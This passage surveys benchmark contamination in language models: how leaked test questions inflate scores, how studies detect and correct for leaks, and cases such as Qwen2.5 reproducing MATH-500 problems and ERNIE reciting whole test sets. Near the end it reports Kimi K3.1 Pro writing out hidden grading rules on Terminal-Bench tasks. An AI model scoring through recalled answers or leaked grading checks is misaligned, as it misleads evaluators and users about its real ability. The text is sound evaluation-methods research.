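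Similar scores on GSM8K and GSM1k are also weak evidence that a model saw no leaked questions, at least for strong models. Mistral Large was the only model in the Mistral family without a gap between the two scores. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral protected only its largest model from leaks, and suggest that strong models learn to reason well enough for a leak not to matter. The arithmetic supports their explanation. Mistral Large solves 85.4% of GSM1k, so recalling one in six of the remaining problems would raise its GSM8K score by just 2.4 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

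A newly written test can also end up in training data. Scale AI committed to publishing GSM1k by June 2025, and models trained after its publication may have seen it. It remains a valid test for Llama 2 as long as nobody adds it to the fine-tuning data.

### Changing the numbers

Altering existing questions takes far less work than writing new ones. For example, changing the number of eggs Janet's ducks lay each day from 16 to 20 changes the correct answer from $18 to $26. A model that still answers $18 has almost certainly recalled the old answer. Most studies don't look for such errors and only compare average scores on the original and altered questions.

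The best-known example is GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2025. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled each with new names and numbers 50 times, giving 5,000 variants. They tested 25 models, which generally did worse on the variants, and concluded that language models lack genuine reasoning ability.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of those models, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters. They point out that 50 variants of one question aren't 50 independent pieces of evidence, because a model that finds the underlying problem hard will fail most of them. They therefore modelled the probability p of a correct answer as

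log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ · V + u

Here V is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original question, u adjusts for each template's difficulty, and b₁ measures how much harder the variants are. b₁ was significantly different from zero for only 8 of the 20 models.

The variants also contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase. When Długosz and colleagues adjusted for number size, measured as the sum of the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in a question, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Microsoft's Phi-2 did worse on the variants when it had to calculate in words, but not when it could write a short program to do the arithmetic. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B are the only two models whose drop Długosz and colleagues attribute purely to patterns learned from training data.

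This weakens the general claim about reasoning, but it doesn't show that the other models are uncontaminated. With only 100 original questions, a drop of a few points is easy to miss. If a model like Yang and colleagues' 13B model had recalled only final answers, it would lose tens of points, so it should still be easy to identify.

A memorized answer can still be right after a question is reworded, but not after its numbers change. A model that relies on memorized answers should therefore do clearly better on paraphrased questions than on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers. *GSM-SEM* (2026) reports the average accuracy of nine models on both. Without worked examples in the prompt, they scored 89.9% on the 100 original questions, 87.6% on paraphrases and 86.2% on GSM-Symbolic. With eight worked examples, they scored 89.6%, 87.1% and 87.1%. The paraphrase and GSM-Symbolic scores are so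 close that memorized answers probably explain little of these models' drop from the original questions.

Altered questions can be easier than the originals. In *VeRA* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered all 1,319 GSM8K questions and one rewritten version of each. GPT-5 scored 96.7% on the originals and 98.6% on the rewritten versions, while Gemini scored 97.1% and 98.6%. The number of questions that both models missed fell from 28 to 10, apparently because rewriting removed some that were badly worded or had a wrong reference answer. Agreement with a wrong reference answer is a sign of a leak. Yang and colleagues' 13B model scored 100% on GSM8K after training on the test itself, higher than either of these far stronger models.

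To allow for altered questions that are harder or easier, researchers can subtract the change in clean models' scores:

excess drop = (original − altered, suspected model) − (original − altered, clean models)

If the suspected model falls from 80% to 70% and clean models of similar ability fall from 78% to 73%, recall or some other cause has to explain only 5 of the 10 points. Dekoninck and colleagues' *ConStat* uses reference models to make a similar correction. Clean models are hard to choose because they need to be about as capable as the suspected model would be without a leak, which is unknown, and their own training data may be contaminated.

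### Two adapters, each with half the answers

Fresh exams and altered questions both involve comparing a model's accuracy on different questions, which may differ in difficulty. Comparing two models on the same question avoids this problem, as long as the only relevant difference between the models is that one has seen the answer. In *LeakScale*, Divyansh Singh set up this comparison for 2,048 small programming tasks, half of them SQL database queries and half Python functions.

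Each task leaves out one value, such as the threshold in a filter, and offers four candidates for it. The right candidate depends on an invented link between the value and a unique key printed in the task, so a model can't work it out. A program inserts the model's choice and runs the result on hidden data. Singh kept only tasks in which the right value passed every check and each wrong value failed at least a quarter of them.

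Singh then trained two LoRA adapters for each model and type of task. One adapter saw the answers to a balanced half of the tasks and the other saw the rest, with the same kinds of additional training text. Both answered every task 16 times. The effect of the leak is

τ = average over tasks of (accuracy with the adapter that saw the answer − accuracy with the other)

The table shows accuracy in per cent and gains in points. "Renamed" means the task also had new names for its tables, columns or data fields.

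| Model and tasks | Answer not seen | Answer seen | Gain | Gain, reworded | Gain, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8 | 28.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7 | 31.9 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0 | 35.7 | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0 | 29.2 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

Accuracy on unseen answers was 25%, the rate expected from guessing, so the whole gain came from recall. All twelve gains are statistically significant.

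The size of the gains is a poor guide to how much a real leak would add. The training data contained each answer 64 times, but the model solved at most 14% of the tasks it would otherwise have missed. Singh scaled the adapters down to 28–44% of their normal strength and sampled at a temperature of 0.7, or 1.8 for Gemma on SQL. Stronger adapters or a lower temperature would probably have produced larger gains. By comparison, Qwen3 8B answered 99.2% of leaked MuSR items correctly after seeing each one 40 times.

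The gains survived rewording, but this is also less surprising than it sounds, because every version of a task kept the same unique key. Half of the leaked training examples were simple lookups that gave only the key, the four candidates and the answer. The model could ignore the description and respond to the key. Ordinary benchmark questions have no such key, although distinctive names and numbers can also identify a question. The gains are therefore good evidence that recall survives rewording when an identifying detail remains, but they don't show whether it survives when no such detail is left.

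Singh trained only one adapter for each half, so the margins of error leave out variation between training runs. Swapping the halves is still worth copying because it allows each task's score when leaked to be compared with its score when held out. With a single split, the leaked half may happen to be easier.

### Planting items to measure the inflation

Random exposure requires control over training, so it works in an experiment but not for a model that was accidentally trained on part of a test. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers prepare for such accidents by planting a few test items in the data before training, each a known number of times. The developer can then measure how the trained model responds to these items and use the results to estimate which other items leaked.

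Their best general method combines three numbers for each test item. The first, m, is the estimated probability that the item leaked, based on how probable the model finds its text. The second, q, is the estimated probability that the model would have answered correctly without a leak, based on how another model handles the item. The third, y, is 1 if the model really did answer correctly and 0 if not. The corrected score is

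(1/n) · Σ [m · q + (1 − m) · y]

Suppose the model correctly answers an item that has a 90% chance of having leaked, and a clean model would have a 40% chance of answering it correctly. The item then counts as 0.9 · 0.4 + 0.1 · 1 = 0.46 of a correct answer instead of 1.

Wei and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two 8B Hubble models, one trained with planted test items and one without. The accuracy of the model trained without them is the true clean accuracy. They repeatedly drew tests of 500 MMLU questions, 30% of them leaked, and compared the estimated score with the true one. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points.

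| Leaked questions | No correction | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| random, 1 copy each | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 1.8 |
| easy ones, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 11.2 |
| medium ones, 64 or 256 copies | 10.3 | 2.0 |
| hard ones, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 15.4 |

The correction works very well when the leaked questions are a random selection and the model has seen them often. When each leaked question appears only once in the training data, there is little inflation to remove, and the method can hardly tell leaked questions from clean ones.

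The last three rows show that the inflation depends heavily on which questions leak. The same number of leaked questions adds almost nothing to the score if the model would have answered them correctly anyway, and 29 of a possible 30 points if it would have missed nearly all of them. The formula used throughout for S assumes that leaked questions are of average difficulty, so it can be badly wrong for an accidental leak. The correction removes only half of the inflation from hard questions, and it makes the score far less accurate when easy ones leak.

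Planting doesn't have to use up much of a test. Ten planted items were enough to calibrate m, because this meant fitting only two numbers. Estimating q well took several hundred clean items. Planted Wikipedia passages often worked about as well as test items, so a developer might not need to use up any test questions.

The simulation covers only exact duplicates. Yang and colleagues trained their 13B model on reworded questions, so this method might not flag the original questions, because their wording differs from the training text. The method also depends on the developer planting items honestly, and someone who trained on a test to top a ranking would have no reason to do that.

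### Rewriting a leaked test

Many researchers have tried to make leaked benchmarks usable again by automatically rewriting the questions. Sun and colleagues evaluated 20 ways of doing this with two measures. Fidelity is the share of questions on which a model that has not trained on the test gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the rewriting. Resistance is the share of rewritten questions on which the model gets the same result before and after it trains on the original test. A good method needs both, because replacing GSM8K with a history exam would give high resistance but would no longer test mathematics.

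The table shows MMLU averages, in per cent, for ten models with 3B to 34B parameters. Resistance was measured on models trained for three epochs on only the original questions.

| Rewriting | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 85.2 |
| synonyms | 93.5 | 85.9 |
| translation into Chinese | 76.1 | 85.5 |
| new wording and context, extra and shuffled options | 68.6 | 88.9 |
| new question requiring analysis of the same topic | 66.6 | 96.4 |

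Replacing words with synonyms left the test almost as vulnerable as before. Translating the questions gave no more protection than synonyms, which fits Yang and colleagues' finding that answers carry over between languages. Translation also changed clean models' results on a quarter of the questions. Only new questions gave strong protection, but they made it a different test. One science question originally asked for the products of mixing hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide, and the new version asked how this reaction compares with other neutralisation reactions. None of the 20 methods combined high fidelity with high resistance.

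Heavy rewriting can also make the answer key wrong. In one case, it added an introduction about the United States to the question "At what age can you vote?", and the original reference answer was no longer correct. Somebody has to check for such errors by hand, which reduces the main advantage of rewriting an exam over writing a new one, that it takes less work.

Fidelity can be low even when rewriting preserves what a question tests. When Hou and colleagues twice sampled one answer to each unchanged GSM8K question from a clean Llama 2 7B, the two results disagreed on 19% of the questions. Averaging 50 answers per question reduced the difference to about 4 percentage points. The MMLU results above avoid this noise because Sun and colleagues took the most probable option, but a clean model can still change its choice for trivial reasons.

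Another approach leaves the test unchanged and interferes with the model's recall while it writes. Hou and colleagues found that one such method, LNE-blocking, brought a contaminated Llama 2 7B's average on GSM8K to within 2.4 points of the clean model's. But its chance of solving an individual problem still differed from the clean model's by 29 points on average, weighting each difficulty level equally, compared with 33 points without intervention. Scores on some problems stayed inflated, while others fell below the clean level. Hou and colleagues' own method detects when the model is falling back onto its most probable answer and makes the next token of that answer no more likely than the runner-up. This reduced the average error to 19 points, which is still too large to recover the clean result on a particular problem.

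The amount of score inflation to correct depends on the model. The models closest to 13B in Sun and colleagues' study have 14B parameters. Three epochs of training on the GSM8K test set raised Qwen2.5-14B's score by 13.3 points and Phi-3-medium's by 4.9, but it raised the score of Vicuna 7B, a chat model based on Llama 2, by 54.7. Phi-3-medium had little room to improve, since it already solved 82.5% of the new problems in GSM1k.

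### When remembering is part of the ability

All these methods treat recall as something to remove from a score, which is more reasonable for some tests than for others. Many MMLU questions ask for facts, and knowing a fact means remembering it. A student who learned a date from last year's exam paper does know the date. If recall is part of the ability being tested, a leak is a problem because the questions are no longer a representative sample of what the model knows about the subject.

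As an invented example, suppose that the subjects in MMLU contain a million facts, that a model knows 55% of them, and that each of the 14,042 questions tests a different one. If the model learns every answer, it gains about 6,300 facts. Its score rises from 55% to 100%, while the share of facts it knows rises from 55% to 55.6%. The new facts are real knowledge, but nearly all of the score increase overstates how much more the model knows about the subjects.

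Training on leaked questions often doesn't teach a model the facts they test. Learning to answer B after a certain string of words teaches it nothing about law or medicine. Yao and colleagues' contaminated models picked options that had been correct for other questions, and the 8B Hubble model could fail a question it had memorised when the format changed.

The answer to a reasoning test question, such as the fact that Janet earns $18, is not useful in itself. Solving the question matters only as evidence that the model can solve other problems, and recalling the answer doesn't provide that evidence. A remembered method, however, can be useful on new problems. Programming is a mixed case, because a good programmer remembers how to write many standard functions but also has to invent new ones.

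Researchers who study contamination draw the line between recall and problem-solving in different places. Długosz and colleagues argue that errors with large numbers shouldn't count as failures of reasoning, so a drop on GSM-Symbolic may not mean that a model reasons any worse. That distinction may not matter to someone who needs correct arithmetic, for example on invoices. Wei and colleagues regard any gain on unleaked questions as part of generalisation, so they don't correct for it. Spiesberger and colleagues would call the same gain shallow if it didn't extend to a related benchmark, as with the gain on the unseen half of MuSR.

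Some would even defend deliberately training models on test-like tasks, because users then get good answers to common tasks whether the model works them out or recalls them. But Spiesberger and colleagues doubt that such a model would handle unfamiliar tasks as well.

The formula for the reported score helps to separate this aim from training on the test itself. Let c be the share of test items that the training data covers and u the share of users' tasks that it covers. The benchmark score and the success rate in use are then

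score = a + c · r · (1 − a)  and  success in use = a + u · r · (1 − a)

With a clean accuracy a of 55% and a rescue rate r of 0.9, a model whose training covers 60% of both the test and users' tasks gets 79% of each right. The test score then matches performance in use, even though much of it comes from memory. If training covers the whole test but only 5% of users' tasks, the model scores 96% on the test and succeeds on 57% of users' tasks. Training to cover common tasks is therefore defensible, but this doesn't justify training on the benchmark meant to measure that coverage. Measuring it requires test items that are no more likely to be in the training data than users' tasks are.

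### A design for a 13B model

An experiment with Llama 2 13B could separate most of these possibilities by combining the methods. Researchers would first split the 1,319 GSM8K test problems at random into two halves with the same mix of difficulty. Three copies of the model would then train for the same number of steps on the same general examples, but each would also get a different set of about 660 mathematics problems. The practice copy would get problems from GSM8K's official training set, copy A would get one half of the test, and copy B would get the other half.

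Some of the gain in Yang and colleagues' experiment may come from learning the format, which the practice copy controls for. Hou and colleagues made a similar comparison with their 7B and 12B models, but they produced each contaminated model by training the clean one further, so it also had more training. Training both models equally from the same starting point would remove that difference. Swapping the halves, as Singh did, would keep a difference in difficulty between them from being mistaken for the effect of a leak.

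All three copies would then take five tests: the leaked half, the same problems with new numbers, the held-out half, GSM1k as a fresh exam, and a related control benchmark. The control should be another set of arithmetic word problems from a different source. The practice copy should be able to solve between 20% and 80% of them, so MATH would be too hard.

The table shows the pattern of scores that each explanation predicts. The scores are invented percentages, based on the assumption that the new-number problems and the fresh exam are as hard as the originals.

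| Explanation | Leaked half | Same, new numbers | Held-out half | Fresh exam | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| practice copy, for comparison | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 45 |
| recall of final answers | 95 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 45 |
| recall of each problem's method | 95 | 80 | 35 | 35 | 45 |
| shallow generalisation | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| better problem-solving | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 65 |
| older leak from pretraining | 55 | 35 | 55 | 35 | 45 |

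Recall of methods has its own row because a model might remember that Janet's problem takes two subtractions and a multiplication, and then carry them out with any numbers. It would pass the altered-question test but still fail on problems it had never seen. With an older leak, the practice copy too would score higher on both halves of GSM8K than on the fresh exam. Comparing the two halves can't reveal such a leak, because the model would have seen both before the experiment began.

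Real results would be a mixture. Suppose that a contaminated copy scores 80% on the leaked half, 45% on the held-out half, 43% on the fresh exam and 46% on the control. Compared with the practice copy, it has gained 45 points on the leaked problems, ten on the held-out problems, eight on the fresh exam and one on the control. Ten of the 45 points therefore also show up as a gain on problems it hasn't seen. The other 35 depend on having seen the particular items, and the rescue rate is (0.80 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45), or 0.64. Whether the ten points gained on both halves count as inflation depends on whether the score is meant to describe GSM8K-style problems or arithmetic in general.

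With a single split, chance differences between the halves would give the gap a standard error of about 2.6 points at an accuracy of 35%. That is small enough to detect an effect like the one in Yang and colleagues' experiment, but it could hide a gap of a few points. Sampling 50 answers per problem would make the estimates for individual problems more reliable. At least three training runs per copy would show how much the results vary, since a single fine-tuning run can go badly wrong, as one of Opoku and Banahene's did.

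An outsider who suspects that a released 13B model was trained on leaked questions can give it the original test, altered questions, a fresh exam and a control benchmark. The outsider can't use the held-out half or the practice copy, because only someone who knows the training data can tell which items leaked.

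## Leaked test questions in real training data and released models

Some developers publish their training data, so outsiders can search it and estimate what share of a benchmark leaked. This share is c in the formula for the reported score, and it was 1 by design in the 13B experiment. Most developers keep their data secret, so researchers can only prompt the finished model with parts of a test and examine what it writes.

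### Three ways to find a leaked question

The method that needs the least compute is string matching, which looks for a run of text that also occurs in a test item. OpenAI counted 13 matching words in a row as contamination for GPT-3 and 50 matching characters for GPT-4. String matching misses reworded questions. It can also flag unrelated ones, such as two algebra items in MMLU that share the options "True, True", "False, False" and so on.

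Embedding search compares texts by meaning, so it can find rewordings, but it needs a cut-off for how similar two texts must be to count as a match. Yang and colleagues found that a cut-off suited to abstract algebra misses reworded questions in sociology. A third method is to ask a strong language model whether a test item and a training text are the same question. Doing this for every pair would take too much computation, so an embedding search first picks the closest candidates.

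Yang and colleagues compared the methods on 200 pairs of MMLU questions, half of them a question with its rewording and half random pairs. They gave each method an F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of flagged pairs that really match and R is the share of matching pairs that the method flagged. Searching for ten words in a row scored 0 on reworded and translated questions. One embedding search scored 0.81 to 0.99 on English rewordings but at most 0.18 on Chinese translations, and the judge scored at least 0.94 on both. The comparison is somewhat kind to the judge. Yang and colleagues' rewriting procedure rejected versions that a detector such as string matching could catch, and random pairs are easier to dismiss than the near misses in a real dataset.

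### Test questions in public datasets

In 2023 Yang and colleagues used an embedding search and a judge to check samples of three large training collections. They found rewordings of 31 of the 164 HumanEval tasks (18.9%) in The Stack, 26 (15.9%) in StarCoder-Data and 14 (8.5%) in RedPajama. They also found 21 (12.8%) in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming examples written by an OpenAI model. Some of these matches could have arisen without copying. One HumanEval task is to sum the numbers from 1 to n, a standard beginner's exercise that also appears in CodeAlpaca. Even the official MATH training set contains rewordings of 79 of the 5,000 test problems, so a developer can train on near-copies of test questions while following the rules.

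If CodeLlama 13B trained on the 31 tasks from The Stack and recalled them as well as in the 13B experiment, its HumanEval score would rise by 0.189 · 0.70 · 0.64, or about 8.5 points, from 36.0% to 44.5%. In ordinary pretraining the gain would probably be much smaller, because the reworded tasks are scattered among far more text.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, searched 46 terabytes of text, but only for exact matches. They cut each test question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters, one starting at each word, and called the question "dirty" if at least 80% of the pieces appeared in the collection. They checked at most 1,000 questions per benchmark. The table shows the percentage of each benchmark's questions that were dirty in The Pile (from 2020), DCLM-baseline (filtered web pages up to 2022) and two unfiltered web crawls from early 2025. OpenBookQA tests elementary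 science and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | First 2025 crawl | Second 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 10.8 | 15.6 | 14.6 | 30.2 |
| GSM8K | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| MATH-500 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 7.8 |
| GPQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| HumanEval | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The search covered only the questions, so a dirty question may have leaked without its answer. Xu and colleagues used a language model to examine the matching documents and found that 82.6% of the dirty entries in DCLM-baseline included the correct answer in the benchmark's own form, while 10.9% had no answer. These percentages are for all 24 benchmarks in the study combined. If they also hold for MMLU, about 23% of its test questions leaked with their answers. At the rescue rate of the 13B experiment, that would add 7 points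 to Llama 2 13B's score, though this is again closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

The figures for the two 2025 crawls differ a lot, perhaps because a page that lists many test questions can be in one crawl and missing from the next. Xu and colleagues found almost none of HumanEval, but they searched mostly web pages and looked for exact copies. Yang and colleagues searched the program code in The Stack for reworded questions and found nearly a fifth of the benchmark.

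Spiesberger and colleagues looked for semantic duplicates, a broader category, in the data of Olmo 3. They searched all of its post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data, and had Gemini 3 Flash judge up to 100 close candidates for each test item in each of five datasets. Every MBPP task had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the problems in a test from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. Olmo 3's developers had filtered their data for test items, but standard filters miss most semantic duplicates. Together, all the filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed only 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

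The CodeForces figure is less certain than the MBPP figure. On human-labelled pairs, the judge wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. At that rate, if errors were independent, an item with 100 unrelated candidates would have a 99.7% chance (1 − 0.945¹⁰⁰) of at least one false match. Gemini 3 Pro then rechecked the flagged pairs, but even a remaining error rate of 1% would leave a 63% chance. This hardly matters for MBPP, because about 90% of the tasks already had a duplicate as their single closest match, but for CodeForces that share was only 28.4%. Spiesberger and colleagues regard 75.9% as a lower bound, since the judge also missed many real duplicates and they left 99% of the pretraining data unsearched. Nobody has measured whether false matches inflate the figure more than missed duplicates lower it.

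Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data also contained the exact copies of ZebraLogic items mentioned earlier, which cover at least 49.5% of the test. Olmo 3 Instruct's score on that test rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during this stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the leak probably caused the rise. If it caused all of it, the rescue rate was only 0.13 (0.045 / (0.495 · 0.716)), compared with 0.69 or more for the 13B model trained on fully reworded questions. Reinforcement learning rewards only answers that the model already finds itself, which may explain why such a large leak raised the score so little.

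### Qwen2.5 and the random rewards

A researcher who doesn't have a model's training data can still test whether the model continues a test question word for word. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried this on 31 models in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, asking each to predict the next five tokens at several points in GSM8K and MATH items. Alibaba's Qwen-1.8B predicted every token correctly for 223 GSM8K training problems and 25 MATH test problems.

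Several groups reported that reinforcement learning raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5, a later generation of the family, even when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the training could only bring out something already in the model. In 2025, researchers disputed whether this was mathematical skill or memorised test questions.

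Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly despite seeing only the first part. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of newer problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced none of the missing text exactly and answered 2% correctly, about the same as Llama. On AIME, an American math competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text for 6 of the 30 problems from 2024 and none from 2025.

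To test the rewards on problems that had not leaked, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic problems, such as 45² − 94/6 followed by several more operations. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on 700 five-step problems and 700 ten-step problems. Correct rewards steadily improved the results. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, although they had clearly raised the same model's accuracy on MATH-500.

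Wu and colleagues conclude that this rules out mathematical skill as the explanation, but the two tests differ in more than contamination. The arithmetic answers are long decimals, so the researchers had to replace the usual right-or-wrong reward with a graded one. The problems also don't require reading or choosing a method. Random rewards might fail on such problems but still help on fresh competition problems, which would have been a closer comparison.

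Reinforcement learning also raised the MATH-500 score largely by fixing a problem with the chat format. Before this training, the model did badly when the prompt used the official chat format, but without that format it already scored about as high as it did after training.

Their account of how random rewards can work doesn't depend on a leak either. The training method, GRPO, limits how far an update can move a token's probability, here to 20% above or below its old value. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02. Since no probability can exceed 1, the limit restricts only decreases, and the token becomes more likely on average. A token at 0.5 can reach both of its limits, 0.4 and 0.6. This would strengthen any answer the model was already confident of, whether it remembered the answer or worked it out. The completion test is good evidence that Qwen2.5 trained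 on MATH-500 questions, but it is much less certain how much of the disputed gain came from that leak.

### Models that recite the next question

A leak on nearly the scale of the 13B experiment became public in November 2026. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) presents a model with 280 billion parameters that uses 14 billion of them for each token. Baidu trained it on 33.5 trillion tokens and released it as it was at the end of pretraining. The launch comparison included models from DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi that have 284 to 310 billion parameters and use 13 to 21 billion per token, according to 智东西's *280B总参数、14B激活！百度开源文心5.5 Flash Base，拿下同尺寸SOTA* (2026), a Chinese news report. ERNIE was ahead in several areas, according to Baidu's figures.

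*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested the same four models on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and kept it from stopping after its answer. A model normally then invents more questions in the same style. ERNIE often wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with their answers. After one OpenBookQA question, 14 of the next 15 items it wrote matched the test completely. On HumanEval, it reproduced the misspelling "examble" from one of the tasks.

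The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the output contained the complete question, all the options or accompanying text, and the reference answer. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing. For HumanEval, the answer was the benchmark's own reference program, so a different working program didn't count. For GSM8K, only the final number had to match. They excluded the current question and the solved examples.

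By this rule, ERNIE reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA and 34.6% of GPQA, as well as the 96.3% of HumanEval and 80.1% of GSM8K mentioned earlier. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8% of HumanEval but only 4.4% of GSM8K. The DeepSeek and Tencent models reproduced 9.1% and 6.7% of HumanEval. Neither they nor MiMo reproduced any complete OpenBookQA or GPQA item.

The study then recalculated each model's scores with every leaked item marked wrong. The first two columns of the table show the averages over the 20 benchmarks before and after this change. The last two columns show alternative calculations from the study's published scores. One drops the recited items from each test instead of marking them wrong, and the other uses only the seven benchmarks on which no model recited more than 0.5% of the items.

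| Model | Reported | Recited items marked wrong | Recited items dropped | Seven little-recited benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 | 78 | 77.6 |
| Hy3-preview-Base (Tencent) | 79.86 | 78.55 | 80 | 82.0 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base (Xiaomi) | 80.01 | 75.03 | 80 | 80.1 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base (Baidu) | 85.17 | 68.55 | 84 | 83.9 |

Marking recited items wrong moves ERNIE from first place to last. ERNIE stays first under either alternative, although its lead over the Tencent model on the seven benchmarks shrinks from 5.3 points to 1.9.

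### How much of ERNIE's score came from the leak

The study calls its adjusted score conservative, and it is a harsh correction for a strong model. A model gets no credit for a recited item even if it could have solved that item without a leak. Dividing the adjusted score by the share of items that ERNIE did not recite gives its accuracy on those items:

accuracy on the rest = adjusted score / (1 − share recited)

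For GSM8K this is 17.21 / 0.199, or about 86.5%. The table compares ERNIE's accuracy on recited items and on other items with the range of scores reported for the other three models, all in per cent.

| Benchmark | Recited | Reported score | Adjusted score | Accuracy on recited items | Accuracy on the rest | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.1 | 91.2 | 17.2 | 92.4 | 86.5 | 71.7–85.3 |
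| OpenBookQA | 85.4 | 98.6 | 14.2 | 98.8 | 97.3 | 88.4–95.8 |
| GPQA | 34.6 | 59.2 | 32.8 | 76.1 | 50.2 | 47.5–50.9 |
| MBPP | 9.2 | 92.6 | 83.6 | 97.8 | 92.1 | 72.2–77.4 |

The clearest sign of inflation is in ERNIE's GPQA results. ERNIE scored 26 points higher on the questions it could recite than on the others, where it matched its rivals. If the two groups of questions are equally hard, the leak raised its GPQA score by about 9 points. The same reasoning gives about 5 points on GSM8K, whereas the adjustment subtracts 74. HumanEval can't be used for this estimate because ERNIE solved all 164 tasks and could recite all but six.

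These estimates are too low if ERNIE also trained on items it didn't recite, and some of its scores suggest that it did. On the MBPP tasks it didn't recite, it still scored about 15 points higher than the best rival. ERNIE may be better at short programs, but the recitation test could easily have missed leaked MBPP tasks because the output limit was 256 tokens, which leaves room for few further tasks. The limit was 1,024 tokens for MBPP+, which uses a selection of the same tasks with stricter checks. ERNIE reproduced 25.4% of the task descriptions in MBPP and 44.7% of those in MBPP+. The limit for MMLU was also 256 tokens, so the 6.9% that ERNIE reproduced there is not comparable with its 85.4% on OpenBookQA.

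A model can also learn an answer without learning to reproduce the question. Yang and colleagues' 13B model was trained only on reworded questions, which this audit does not count as matches, so it might well have passed.

The result also depends on the matching rule. ERNIE's adjusted average falls to 60.93 if an item counts as recited when the question alone is reproduced, and to 62.94 if the options must match too. Under the stricter rule, marking recited items wrong cuts ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100% to 3.7%. Its score on HumanEval+, which has the same 164 tasks with more thorough checks, drops only from 84.8% to 78.7%. ERNIE recited almost all of the tasks in both benchmarks, but HumanEval+ has different reference programs, and ERNIE had mostly memorised the original ones.

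The adjustment also penalises some items that probably did not leak. A model that sees one sentence of a WinoGrande pair can often write the other. All four models "recited" 13 to 14% of WinoGrande, and those items were marked wrong even though, according to the study, this is not evidence of leakage. WinoGrande accounts for about a third of the points that the DeepSeek and Tencent models lost, so leaks affected these two models even less than their small losses suggest.

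ERNIE gained only a few points on GSM8K from a leak of at least 80.1% of the test because it could already solve most of the problems. The same leak would raise Llama 2 13B's score from 28.7% to about 82% (0.287 + 0.801 · 0.93 · 0.713), assuming that training on the leaked questions fixed 93% of those it would otherwise miss, as in the 13B experiment. Released models can therefore have leaks large enough to give a weak 13B model an unrealistic score, although the same leak is hard to detect from a strong model's score.

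### Accident or intent

Test questions get into training data in many ordinary ways. Xu and colleagues traced matches found with Infini-gram mini to online quizzes that reuse benchmark questions, blogs and papers that quote them as examples, and the websites the benchmark's creators took them from. Spiesberger and colleagues think the contamination they studied was probably accidental. They add that it would be unfair to treat Olmo 3 as unusually contaminated, since they could find the problem only because its developers publish their data.

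Tests built from public software have the same problem. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* announced that the company had dropped this widely used programming benchmark, citing faulty tests and leakage into training data. A test's grading rules can leak too. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, wrote out grading rules that were not in its instructions on 9 of 63 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. On a music task, it listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden checks required. An automatic judge made these counts, so some cases may be lucky guesses.

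ERNIE wrote out long runs of items in test order, which suggests that its training data contained whole test files or copies of them, rather than scattered quotations. Exact copies of GPQA questions were also rare in the 2025 web crawls, at 2% or less, while ERNIE reproduced more than a third of the test. If these files were common in ordinary web data, the other three models should have reproduced OpenBookQA and GPQA too. The files probably appeared many times or late in ERNIE's training, because a few early copies had little lasting effect in experiments with smaller models.

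None of this shows whether anyone at Baidu meant to train on the tests. Someone may have added the files to raise the scores, or a team may have collected public question sets for training and failed to remove the test portions. A filter that the other companies applied may also have failed. Repeated copies don't prove intent, since popular benchmarks appear in many places online and developers often repeat data they consider high-quality.

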